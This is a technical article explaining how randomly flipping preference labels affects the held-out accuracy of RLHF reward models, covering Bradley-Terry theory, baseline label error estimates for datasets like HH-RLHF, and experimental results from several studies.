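# Reward model accuracy when preference labels are flipped at random

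## Pairwise reward models and how labels are flipped in experiments

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is used because human graders could not score that much text. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe it as a proxy for human preferences. When the reward model scores a worse response above a better one, training pushes the language model towards the worse one.

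Reward models learn from comparisons made by people or other AI systems, and some of those comparisons are mistaken. To find out how many mistakes a reward model can tolerate, researchers flip the preference label in a randomly chosen share of a dataset's comparisons, so that the rejected response is marked as preferred. They then train a reward model on the altered dataset and test it on comparisons whose labels they did not flip.

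### A preference pair and the Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that records which response the annotator preferred. In dataset files, the preferred response is usually called "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists one pair from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, as a clear labelling mistake. In that pair, a user who has heard that board games suit a date asks for other ideas. One response stays with board games and offers to design a custom one, while the other suggests dancing, the beach, a hike or cooking together. The annotator chose the board game response.

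A typical reward model, as Duan and colleagues describe it, starts from a pretrained language model. This backbone turns the prompt and response into a vector of features, and an added linear layer turns the vector into the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. Training adjusts both the backbone and the linear layer.

Since annotators supply comparisons and no scores, training needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. The probability that y_w wins is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, or sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a growing lead pushes it towards 1. A Bradley-Terry reward model trains by minimizing, on average over the pairs,

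L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.

Suppose, partway through training, the model gives the list of date ideas a score of 1.2 and the board-game reply 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69. If the annotator had labelled the pair correctly, the loss would be −log 0.69 = 0.37, and the next training step would widen the difference by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The label in the dataset is wrong, which reverses the sign of the difference in the loss. The loss is therefore −log 0.31 = 1.17, and the step narrows the difference by an amount proportional to 0.69. Because the model already ranks this pair correctly, the wrong label changes the difference more than twice as much as the right one would. The model can still learn the right ranking overall, because random flips at a rate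 below 50% leave most labels correct.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss. Held-out accuracy is the share of test pairs with unflipped labels in which the model scores the preferred response higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.8. Random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%.

### From dataset to accuracy curve

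*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), for example, used HH-RLHF with a fixed split of 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. The flip rate, p, is the share of training pairs whose labels the experimenter deliberately swaps, and Wu tested rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. At each rate, Wu drew that share of training pairs at random and exchanged their "chosen" and "rejected" labels, leaving the text unchanged.

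Wu then trained a new model at each flip rate, with the same settings and one pass through the data, and repeated each run with different random seeds. Wu used five seeds for DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and three for Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion. All 40 models scored the same 8,552 test pairs with unflipped labels. The curve plots mean accuracy against flip rate.

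The seeds matter because two runs at the same flip rate reach slightly different accuracies. The test set adds uncertainty too. With 8,552 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. Comparisons between models are more precise than that because all the models are tested on the same pairs, but a drop of a few tenths of a point in a single run is still weak evidence of a real difference.

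Researchers must also decide whether to flip labels in the validation data, the pairs they use to tune settings or decide when to stop training. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped labels there as well and left only the test sets unmodified. This is more realistic, because a developer with a noisy dataset has no clean subset to tune on.

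### Coin tosses, exact shares and random labels

Wu flipped the labels on an exact share of the pairs. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) instead flipped each pair's label independently with probability p. Both methods produce uniform flips, in which every training pair has the same chance of being flipped, whatever its content. Under the second method, the share actually flipped varies around p, but its standard deviation is only 0.11 percentage points for 160,800 pairs at p = 0.30. For 1,000 pairs it would be 1.4 points, which is enough to notice.

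Recent papers still flip each preference label at random with probability p. *PLC-DPO* (2026) flips labels at rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30% in UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings come from GPT-4, and uses one random seed so that every method is trained on the same corrupted pairs. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) defines p over the whole range from 0 to 1. Both papers study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but they flip labels the same way as reward model experiments do.

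Flip rates of 50% and above are not useful tests of robustness. At p = 1 every label is reversed, and a model can learn the reversed ranking as easily as the original. At p = 0.5 the label carries no information about which response the annotator preferred. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats that condition as an ablation that removes the signal. Its labels record which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, but the same logic applies. The 50% rate is still worth running as a check on the setup, since held-out accuracy should be near chance.

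Shen and colleagues note that work on image classification instead replaces the true label with a random one. With only two possible labels, the random label matches the original half the time, so replacing a share q of the labels gives a flip rate of q/2. Replacing 60% of preference labels is therefore the same as flipping 30%, and replacing all of them is the same as flipping half.

Robustness figures for image classification do not carry over directly to preference pairs, because image datasets usually have more than two classes. Replacing 60% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with uniformly random ones makes 54% of all labels wrong, but the correct class still has 46% of the labels, compared with 6% for each wrong class. With preference pairs, a 54% error rate would put the wrong answer in the majority.

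### What an unflipped test label is worth

The test pairs that papers often describe as clean are usually only unflipped. They come from the same annotators as the training pairs and contain the same kinds of mistakes, such as the wrong label on the date ideas. Baseline label error, b, is the share of labels that are already wrong before anyone flips any.

In training, a label ends up wrong if it was wrong and the experimenter left it alone, or if it was right and the experimenter swapped it. The total error is

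b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p − 2bp.

With b = 0.12 and p = 0.30, this comes to 0.12 + 0.30 − 0.072 = 0.348. The total is smaller than the plain sum because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. The left end of the accuracy curve also moves, because the point plotted at 0% flips has 12% error. Only the 50% point stays in place, since b cancels out of the formula when p = 0.50.

In testing, the model agrees with the recorded label when both are right or when both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is a, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, the measured accuracy is

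a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b = b + (1 − 2b)a.

With b = 0.12 again, a true accuracy of 80% would be measured as 0.12 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 72.8%, and a perfect model could reach only 88%. This is also why experiments leave the test labels unflipped. Flipping 30% of otherwise perfect test labels would lower a model's measured accuracy from 80% to 62%, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

The formula's assumption that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' can fail. Annotators err more on some pairs than on others, and a model that has learned one of their biases, such as favouring long answers, repeats their mistakes and scores higher than the formula predicts. Some test sets have fewer wrong labels than most. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) reports that wrongly labelled pairs were removed by hand from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

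### Estimates of baseline error in public datasets

No one can measure b directly because, as Yeh and Li point out, there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct. Some pairs may not have a correct label at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another considers too verbose. Every estimate of b therefore relies on a second judgment of the same pairs, and it depends a good deal on whose judgment is used.

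HH-RLHF has had the most scrutiny. Three members of Yeh and colleagues' laboratory relabelled 160 of its pairs, with extra options for "both are good" and "both are bad". By majority vote, the rejected response was better in 25% of pairs (give or take about seven points, given the sample size), and both were bad in another 25%. The relabellers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Where they disagreed, plain mislabelling explained 2% of cases, and nearly all the rest came from subjective questions, different criteria, or different thresholds for the same criterion.

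The error rate b can also be estimated from how often people agree with each other. In Wu's study, 50 online participants agreed with existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, while Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for the dataset itself. When two people both make mistakes, they agree less often than either is right. If both err independently at the same rate, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%, and 56.1% implies about 33%. Shen and colleagues quote two older agreement figures, 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, which convert in the same way to error rates of roughly 14% and 16%.

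Other estimates come from comparing the labels with reward model scores. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), researchers trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that the rejected response had the higher average score in about 25% of the training pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on all the human labels disagreed with the label on 25% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. A reward model can fit errors in its own training data, so this method can miss them, but the match with the human relabelling is reassuring.

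In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that an independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs in four popular datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The 20–30% disagreement includes the reward model's mistakes as well as label errors. By the earlier formula for combining two sources of error, if the reward model errs on 15% of pairs, independently of the annotators, a disagreement of 25% implies a label error of about 14%.

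Pan and colleagues report the widest range of error rates. Using Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, they estimate an error rate of 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer, 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP, a dataset of Reddit responses. The HH-RLHF figure is probably too high as an estimate of mislabeled pairs. It is based on 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so Cleanlab seems to have checked responses one at a time, which is harder than comparing two.

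Reversing suspect labels and training a model on the result is one way to check whether they were backwards. Yeh and Li scored each pair with six public reward models, reversed the label if a majority ranked the responses the other way, trained a language model on the resulting data with DPO, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The average score rose from 6.00 to 7.01 on HH-RLHF but fell from 6.32 to 3.18 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where deleting the suspect pairs instead raised it from 6.32 to 8.48. Apparently, many of the suspect labels in HH-RLHF were backwards and many of those in PKU-SafeRLHF were not, which fits Pan and colleagues' low estimate for that dataset.

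A baseline error of around 25% is fairly well supported for HH-RLHF. With that baseline, a nominal flip rate of 30% means that 40% of the training labels are wrong, and a perfect model would score 75% on the test set. Estimates for the other datasets vary too much to settle on a number. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. For HH-RLHF that would be about 8,000 pairs, which is enough for a precise estimate, though the experts would still disagree with each other on some pairs.

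### Retained accuracy and above-chance accuracy

Shen and colleagues report retained accuracy, which is accuracy at a given flip rate divided by accuracy without flips. At 30% flips, their models retained between 78.9% and 95.4%. Such figures can understate the damage, because random guessing already gives 50% accuracy on pairs. A model that falls from 65% to 50% does no better than chance, yet it retains 50/65, or 77%, of its accuracy. A model that falls from 80% to 50% retains only 62.5%, so the model that started out worse looks more robust even though both end up at chance.

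The share of accuracy a model retains can understate the effect of flipped labels, because random guessing already scores 50%. Above-chance accuracy corrects for this by subtracting 50 percentage points from held-out accuracy. The smallest model in the study by Shen and colleagues, with 350 million parameters, retained 88.6% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF when 30% of labels were flipped. If its accuracy started at 65%, it fell to 57.6%, and its above-chance accuracy fell by about half, from 15 points to 7.6.

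Above-chance accuracy is also a better measure when some test labels are wrong. Subtracting one half from the formula for measured accuracy shows that measured above-chance accuracy is the true value multiplied by (1 − 2b). This factor is the same at every flip rate, so it cancels when one value is divided by another. For example, if a model's true accuracy falls from 80% to 65% and b = 0.12, its measured accuracy falls from 72.8% to 61.4%. Above-chance accuracy falls by half in both cases, from 30 points to 15 on the true values and from 22.8 to 11.4 on the measured ones. Retained accuracy, however, is 81% on the true values and 84% on the measured ones.

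## What theory predicts about accuracy as more labels are flipped

If a fraction b of test labels are wrong, a reward model's measured accuracy above chance is multiplied by (1 − 2b). Flipped labels in a training set weaken the evidence the model learns from in a similar way. If annotators tend to prefer one of two responses, flipping labels at rate p multiplies the size of that preference by (1 − 2p). Below a 50% flip rate, that response is still more likely to be labelled as preferred, so a model with unlimited data could learn the same ranking at a flip rate of 40% as at zero. In a finite dataset, the weaker preference is harder to detect, so accuracy falls slowly at first and then quickly as the flip rate nears 50%.

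### Why the best ranking stays the same below 50%

Suppose annotators who compare responses A and B to the same prompt choose A with probability h. After random flips, a label can favour A for two reasons. Either the annotator chose A and the experimenter left the label alone, which has probability (1 − p)h, or the annotator chose B and the experimenter swapped the label, which has probability p(1 − h). The probability that a label in the flipped dataset favours A is the sum of the two:

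h′ = (1 − p)h + p(1 − h) = (1 − 2p)h + p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

h′ − ½ = (1 − 2p)(h − ½).

As long as p is below 0.5, the factor (1 − 2p) is positive, so h′ is on the same side of one half as h. At a flip rate of 30%, a 90–10 preference becomes 66–34 and a 55–45 preference becomes 52–48. A model that predicts the majority label after flipping on every pair also predicts the original majority label, so its held-out accuracy is as high as it would be without flips.

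*ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) derives this formula for preference pairs and shows that a model that minimizes the DPO loss on flipped data predicts h′ instead of h. The result also applies to reward models because the DPO loss has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry loss.

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed the model of independent random flips in 1988, long before RLHF. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) extended the theory to classes with different flip rates. Unequal rates move the decision boundary. If 40% of positive labels and 10% of negative labels flip, the best classifier for the noisy labels predicts "positive" only when the probability that the original label is positive exceeds 80%. When the rates are equal, the boundary stays at 50%.

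Uniform flipping reverses both labels at the same rate. Unequal rates are also less of a problem for preference pairs, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and swapping them reverses the label. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use this property to replace two unequal rates with a single average rate.

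When a reward model falls short of the best possible ranking, its shortfall in accuracy is 1/(1 − 2p) times as large on the original labels as on labels flipped with probability p. For example, if a pair's original labels split 90–10, ranking it the wrong way round loses 80 points of accuracy on those labels, but only 32 points on labels with 30% flips. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general bound with the same factor. Flips in validation data therefore shrink the measured differences between settings when tuning a reward model. At p = 0.30, two settings that differ by 5 points of true accuracy differ by only 2 points on the validation set.

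Menon and colleagues also show that random flips change every threshold except 50%. For example, a developer who wants to keep only pairs on which annotators would agree at least 80% of the time would need a cutoff of 62% in data with 30% flips. The developer has to know the flip rate to calculate that cutoff.

### How flips shrink the reward margin

Flips preserve the order of the two responses but bring their scores closer together. Write m for A's score minus B's. If the flipped labels favour A with probability h′, the expected Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is

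−h′ log σ(m) − (1 − h′) log σ(−m).

This is smallest when σ(m) = h′, so the best margin is m = ln(h′/(1 − h′)). For h = 0.9, the best margin without flips is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With p = 0.30, h′ is 0.66 and the best margin falls to ln(0.66/0.34), which is also 0.66 after rounding.

Even if every annotator prefers A, each label favours A with probability 1 − p after flipping, so the best margin is ln((1 − p)/p). No pair can have a larger best margin.

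| Flip rate | Best margin, h = 0.6 | Best margin, h = 0.9 | Best margin, h = 0.99 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | none |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.52 | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Large margins shrink proportionally more than small ones. At 30% flips, the margin for h = 0.6 is about 40% of its original size, while the margin for h = 0.99 is 18%. The second margin is 11 times the first without flips, but only five times the first at 30% flips.

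The shrinkage comes from the form of the logistic loss. The loss on a reversed label exceeds the loss on the original label by exactly m, the margin in favour of the original label. Flipping a share p of the labels therefore adds p times the average margin to the expected loss, which penalises large margins. For a pair on which all annotators agree, widening the margin lowers the original loss at a rate of 1 − σ(m) and raises the penalty at a rate of p. The margin stops growing once 1 − σ(m) has fallen to p.

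Smaller margins also make flipped labels harder to find. A common way to clean data is to discard the pairs with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues calculate how accurate a model must be for this to work. For pairs with a 60–40 preference and 30% flips, the model's predicted probability must be within 4 percentage points of its best value to guarantee that a correct label has a lower loss than a flipped one. A model partway through training may not be that accurate.

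Liang and colleagues conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant because their standard requires the model's probabilities to stay the same, and flips change them. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) prove that DPO and four of its variants fail a similarly strict standard, which requires the learned parameters to be the same with and without flips. Neither finding contradicts the result about rankings, because a model can fail both standards and still rank every pair correctly.

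### The limit set by one score per response

A reward model gives each response a single score, so the margin for any pair is the difference between two scores. If A beats B by 2.20 and B beats C by 2.20, A must beat C by 4.40. The model therefore can't choose the best margin for every pair separately, as the argument so far has assumed.

Without flips, the true margins add up in the same way, provided that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Flips shrink the margins so that they no longer add up. At 30% flips, the best margin is 0.66 for A over B and 0.66 for B over C, which add up to 1.33 before rounding, but the best margin for A over C is only 0.82. No set of scores can match all three margins, so training produces a compromise between them.

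The compromise can put responses in the wrong order if some pairs appear much more often than others. Suppose four responses to a prompt have true scores of 5.0 for A, 4.4 for B, 2.2 for C and 0 for D, and the dataset compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D. At 30% flips, the best margins for these comparisons are 0.83, 0.66 and 0.66. With D's score set to 0, the fitted scores are 0.83 for A, 1.33 for B and 0.66 for C. B wrongly outranks A, even though the flip rate is well below 50%, because A's lead over D depends on one comparison, which can contribute at most 0.85, while B's lead is the sum of two. A few direct comparisons of A with B would narrow the gap, and enough of them would restore the right order.

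More data of the same kind would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited labels for each comparison. Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimizing any of a broad class of losses, including the logistic loss, gives a reward that ranks responses correctly. Their proof assumes that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data and that the best reward model gets the best margin for each pair. Flips break the second condition for the logistic loss. Menon and colleagues warn that their result on unchanged optimal classifiers may fail when the model can represent only some functions. They cite an extreme case from 2008. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed that, under uniform flips, minimizing a convex loss (the logistic loss is one) with a linear model can produce a classifier little better than random guessing.

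In theory, a different loss function can avoid the problem. If the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to 1, a model whose average loss on the original labels is L has an average loss on flipped labels of

(1 − p)L + p(1 − L) = (1 − 2p)L + p.

A loss is symmetric if its values at m and −m always add up to the same constant, where m is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. With a symmetric loss and fewer than 50% of labels flipped, the model with the lowest expected loss on the original labels also has the lowest on the flipped ones, however limited the set of models. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014), by Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, gives an early proof. Nishimori and colleagues apply the idea to reward models, using losses such as σ(−m), and note that these losses recover the ranking of the rewards but not their true size.

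*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) keeps the logistic loss but corrects it for flipped labels. The corrected loss is (1 − p) times the loss on the recorded label minus p times the loss on the reversed label, all divided by (1 − 2p), where p is the probability that a label is flipped. On average this equals the loss on the original labels, so the correction restores the margins as well as the ranking. It requires knowing or estimating p.

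The limit is probably less serious for ordinary preference datasets than the four-response example suggests. HH-RLHF and the usual version of UltraFeedback have two responses per prompt, so each prompt has only one comparison and there is no chain of margins to add up. Conflicts can still arise because the model uses the same features to score responses to different prompts, but theory gives no estimate of how often they change a ranking.

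### How much data the flips use up

In a finite dataset, flips reduce accuracy even where the best ranking is unchanged. Suppose the more specific of two answers wins 55% of the time. To learn this, a model has to detect a 5-point margin over 50% despite large chance variation in the labels. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers the win rate to 52%, which cuts the margin to 2 points but leaves the chance variation almost the same. The random error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a margin 0.4 times as large takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels.

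For nearly balanced pairs, then, n labels with a flip rate of p carry about as much information as (1 − 2p)²n labels without flips. For other pairs, the chance variation changes too. A label that favours A with probability h has a variance of h(1 − h), and after flips the variance is h′(1 − h′). The share of the information that remains is therefore

(1 − 2p)² × h(1 − h) / (h′(1 − h′)).

Fisher information, the standard measure of how much information data contain about an unknown quantity, gives the same ratio. Expressing the loss as a number of doublings is useful because researchers often report how much accuracy improves when the dataset doubles.

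| Flip rate | Information left, nearly balanced pairs | Doublings lost | Information left, 90–10 pairs | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 0.64 | 39% | 1.36 |
| 20% | 36% | 1.47 | 17% | 2.57 |
| 30% | 16% | 2.64 | 6.4% | 3.96 |
| 40% | 4% | 4.64 | 1.5% | 6.08 |

Flips remove more information from clear-cut pairs than from close ones because the labels on clear-cut pairs were more reliable to begin with. When annotators choose A 99% of the time, a single label is nearly enough to identify the preferred response, and flipping 30% of labels removes more than 99% of the information each one carries. Clear-cut pairs are still easier to learn than close ones. At a 30% flip rate, detecting a 55–45 preference takes about 70 times as many labels as detecting a 90–10 one.

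Existing label errors bring real datasets closer to the nearly balanced case. If 25% of labels are already wrong, as in HH-RLHF, even a pair with an obvious right answer has an h of only 0.75. Flipping 30% of the labels then leaves such a pair with 12.5% of its information, and making up that loss would take three doublings of the data.

The factor (1 − 2p) also appears in formal guarantees. For a simplified model with d adjustable parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their corrected loss gives an estimation error of order (1/(1 − 2p))√(d/n) from n pairs, the same bound as for (1 − 2p)²n pairs without flips. Natarajan and colleagues find that bounds for general binary classifiers also grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p) when both labels are flipped at the same rate. These guarantees are upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that flips must increase it this much. The information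 calculation shows that an increase of this size is unavoidable, at least when estimating a preference from labels alone.

Multiplying the number of lost doublings by the accuracy gained per doubling gives a rough forecast of the accuracy lost. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling a dataset of summary comparisons raises accuracy by 1.1%. At that rate, 30% flips would lower accuracy by about 3% and 40% flips by about 5%. In their own experiments, the gain per doubling was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 2.4–4.7% depending on the model. That implies a loss of 6–12% at 30% flips, close to the 6–15% they measured on that dataset. The forecast assumes that each doubling adds the same accuracy, so it probably understates the loss when flips leave so little information that the model is back on the steep early part of its learning curve.

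Flipping labels can therefore remove most of the information in a large dataset and lower accuracy only a little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* a similar pattern for policies trained against a reward model. The improvement in reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They did not flip labels uniformly, but if the same relationship holds for uniform flips, flipping 30% of the labels on 300,000 nearly balanced pairs would leave the equivalent of 48,000 comparisons and lower the achievable improvement by only about 8%.

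### Why the curve starts shallow and then steepens

For nearly balanced pairs, going from no flips to 10% means that about 1.56 times as many labels are needed to provide the same information. Going from 30% to 40% requires four times as many labels, and going from 40% to 45% requires four times as many again. At 49% flips, only 0.04% of the information is left, so 100,000 labels provide about as much information as 40 unflipped ones.

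Accuracy also has a plateau, because a model can lose some evidence about a pair and still rank it correctly. Suppose a model trained without flips estimates a pair's margin with a normally distributed random error, and the true margin is twice the standard deviation of that error. The model then ranks the pair correctly 98% of the time. Flipping labels at rate p multiplies the margin by roughly (1 − 2p) and leaves the error about the same, so accuracy falls to 95% at a flip rate of 10%, 88% at 20%, 79% at 30%, 66% at 40% and 50% at 50%. Four times as much data would halve the error, making the original margin four standard deviations. Accuracy would then stay above 99% up to 20% flips before falling to 95% at 30% and 79% at 40%. A bigger dataset lengthens the plateau, but accuracy still falls to 50% at a flip rate of 50%, so the final drop is steeper.

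Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this shape for DPO and related methods. They model the internal features of a language model as two clusters of points on a sphere. One answer is correct for prompts in the first cluster, and the opposite answer is correct for prompts in the second. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate stays near zero for every flip rate up to

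½ − C√(log N / N),

where N is the number of training pairs and C depends on how tight the clusters are. The formula doesn't fix the exact size of C, so it can't say whether a particular dataset will tolerate, say, 35% flips. It does show how the safe range grows. Increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the gap between the guaranteed range and 50% nearly eight times smaller. The number of pairs needed to stay accurate at flip rate p grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2p)², apart from logarithmic factors, in line with the information calculation.

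Much of the earlier theory describes models that have fully minimized their training loss. Im and Li instead study a limited number of training steps, which is closer to how developers fine-tune language models. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover long training, in which a flexible model can begin to memorize individual wrong labels. To check their assumption about clusters, they measured the features of Llama-3.1-8B on short statements about a model's own behaviour. The features of examples with the same answer pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to their mean (1 is identical). Ranking two long responses is much harder than choosing between two fixed answers to such a statement, and the features may not separate cleanly. When preferences are close or overlap, their theory predicts a much shorter plateau, or none.

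They also prove, by symmetry, that the curve is nearly straight near a 50% flip rate. Reversing every label changes a flip rate of p to 1 − p and makes the model learn the opposite ranking, so 60% accuracy at 45% flips implies 40% accuracy at 55%. The curve must therefore look the same when rotated half a turn about the point where the flip rate and accuracy are both 50%, so it cannot bend there.

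### At 50% and above

When p = 0.5, h′ is 0.5 for every pair, whatever h was. The best margin is zero for all pairs, no information is left, and collecting more labels doesn't help. A model can still fit accidental patterns in a finite training set, but these are unrelated to the original preferences. Im and Li show that the model's expected accuracy in their setting is exactly 50%.

Baseline label error does not move this point, because b drops out of the formula for total error at p = 0.5. But if most annotators get a certain kind of pair wrong, a model learns the wrong ranking for those pairs even without flips.

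When more than 50% of labels are flipped, most labels favor the wrong response, and the labels become informative again. Since (1 − 2p)² is the same for a flip rate p of 70% as for 30%, a model trained at 70% learns the reversed ranking as well as one trained at 30% learns the right one. Anyone who knew the flip rate was 70% could reverse every label to get a dataset with 30% flips.

The labels alone are not enough to determine whether more or fewer than half of them were flipped. Replacing h with 1 − h and p with 1 − p leaves h′ unchanged, so a dataset with 70% flips looks the same as one with 30% flips from annotators who hold the opposite preferences. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the flip rate from the comparisons alone, but according to the paper this works only for rates below one half. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information,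 such as a small set of comparisons with trusted labels.

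## Experiments built to measure accuracy at each flip rate

Theory gives the general shape of the accuracy curve, but only experiments can show how many points a particular dataset loses at 10% or 30% flips. Shen and colleagues compared four datasets in 2024, and Wu examined one of them, HH-RLHF, more closely in 2026. Both describe accuracy as almost unaffected by flips up to about 30%, but they measured larger losses than this suggests, especially on HH-RLHF.

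### Four datasets at 30% flips

Shen and colleagues wanted simple ways to compare preference datasets, including by their tolerance of flipped labels. They chose HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a collection of votes from a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. They removed ties from LMSYS and excluded examples longer than 512 tokens. On each dataset they trained reward models from four base models: OPT (350 million parameters), TinyLlama (one billion) and two versions of Llama 2 (seven billion each), one of them tuned for chat. They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the RewardBench benchmark.

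The table summarises retained accuracy on the held-out pairs when 30% of the training labels are flipped.

| Dataset | Lowest of four models | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 78.9% | 92.7% | 87.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 84.9% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 93.3% | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| LMSYS | 92.4% | 95.4% | 94.3% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that performance "remains unaffected by label flipping until 30-40%" of labels are flipped. That is generous even for the two best rows, because a model that starts at 75% accuracy and retains 95% of it ends at about 71%, losing 15% of its above-chance accuracy.

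The description is wrong for HH-RLHF, where the untuned Llama 2 model retained only 78.9% of its accuracy. If it started at 65%, it fell to 51.3%, barely better than guessing. If it started at 70%, it fell to 55.2%. This could be one bad run, since the table gives a single percentage per model with no margin of error, and the chat version of the same model retained 92.7%. But even without the untuned model, HH-RLHF has the lowest mean retention, at 90.5% compared with 92.6% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

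The high baseline label error in HH-RLHF probably explains much of the difference. Shen and colleagues also suspect that HH-RLHF has more baseline noise than the other datasets, because ranking confidence drops at a lower flip rate in models trained on it.

### RewardBench categories that held and categories too weak to judge

RewardBench sorts its pairs into four categories. Chat covers ordinary requests, and Chat Hard has pairs in which the worse answer looks good. Safety tests whether a model prefers refusals when they are appropriate, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. Shen and colleagues saw no significant change in Chat or Safety scores until 40% of the training labels were flipped.

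In Chat Hard and Reasoning, most of the study's models were too weak for flips to make a visible difference. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a paper on a later preference dataset, interprets the study's results as showing that the chat version of Llama 2 scored below 55% on Chat Hard after training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. A model at 55% can lose only five percentage points before it reaches chance, so a flat curve in that category is not evidence of robustness.

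The RewardBench evidence for a long plateau therefore comes from the two categories that the models could already handle. Theory predicts a longer plateau in those categories because pairs with an obvious answer take far fewer labels to learn. The 40% figure may not apply to pairs that differ in subtle ways.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether a dataset that starts out behind another overtakes it as flips increase. They found no such crossings on RewardBench. Crossings were possible because a bigger dataset should have a longer plateau and could overtake a smaller one that suits the task better. In their experiments, a dataset's content mattered more than its size, with 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF outperforming 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The absence of crossings is a modest finding because they tested only four datasets, but it means a developer could choose between these datasets without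 knowing exactly how noisy the labels are.

### Wu's accuracy curve for HH-RLHF

Wu's experiment is narrower but much better at measuring small changes. It covers only HH-RLHF, with five random seeds per flip rate for DeBERTa-v3-base and three for Gemma-2-2B. Each model made a single pass through the 160,800 training pairs, taking 3,350 steps with batches of 48. A model that sees each flipped label only once has little opportunity to memorize it.

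Compared with models trained without flips, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%. These drops are almost certainly DeBERTa's. Wu's table doesn't name the model, but its statistical tests use five seeds and 25 pairs of seeds, and only DeBERTa had five seeds. The drops also fit Wu's statement that DeBERTa stays above 61% up to 30% flips and falls to chance at 50%.

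Wu plots Gemma's accuracy on a chart without printing the values, and reports the same overall pattern as for DeBERTa. Gemma's drops can't be stated to a tenth of a point, so the calculations below apply only to DeBERTa.

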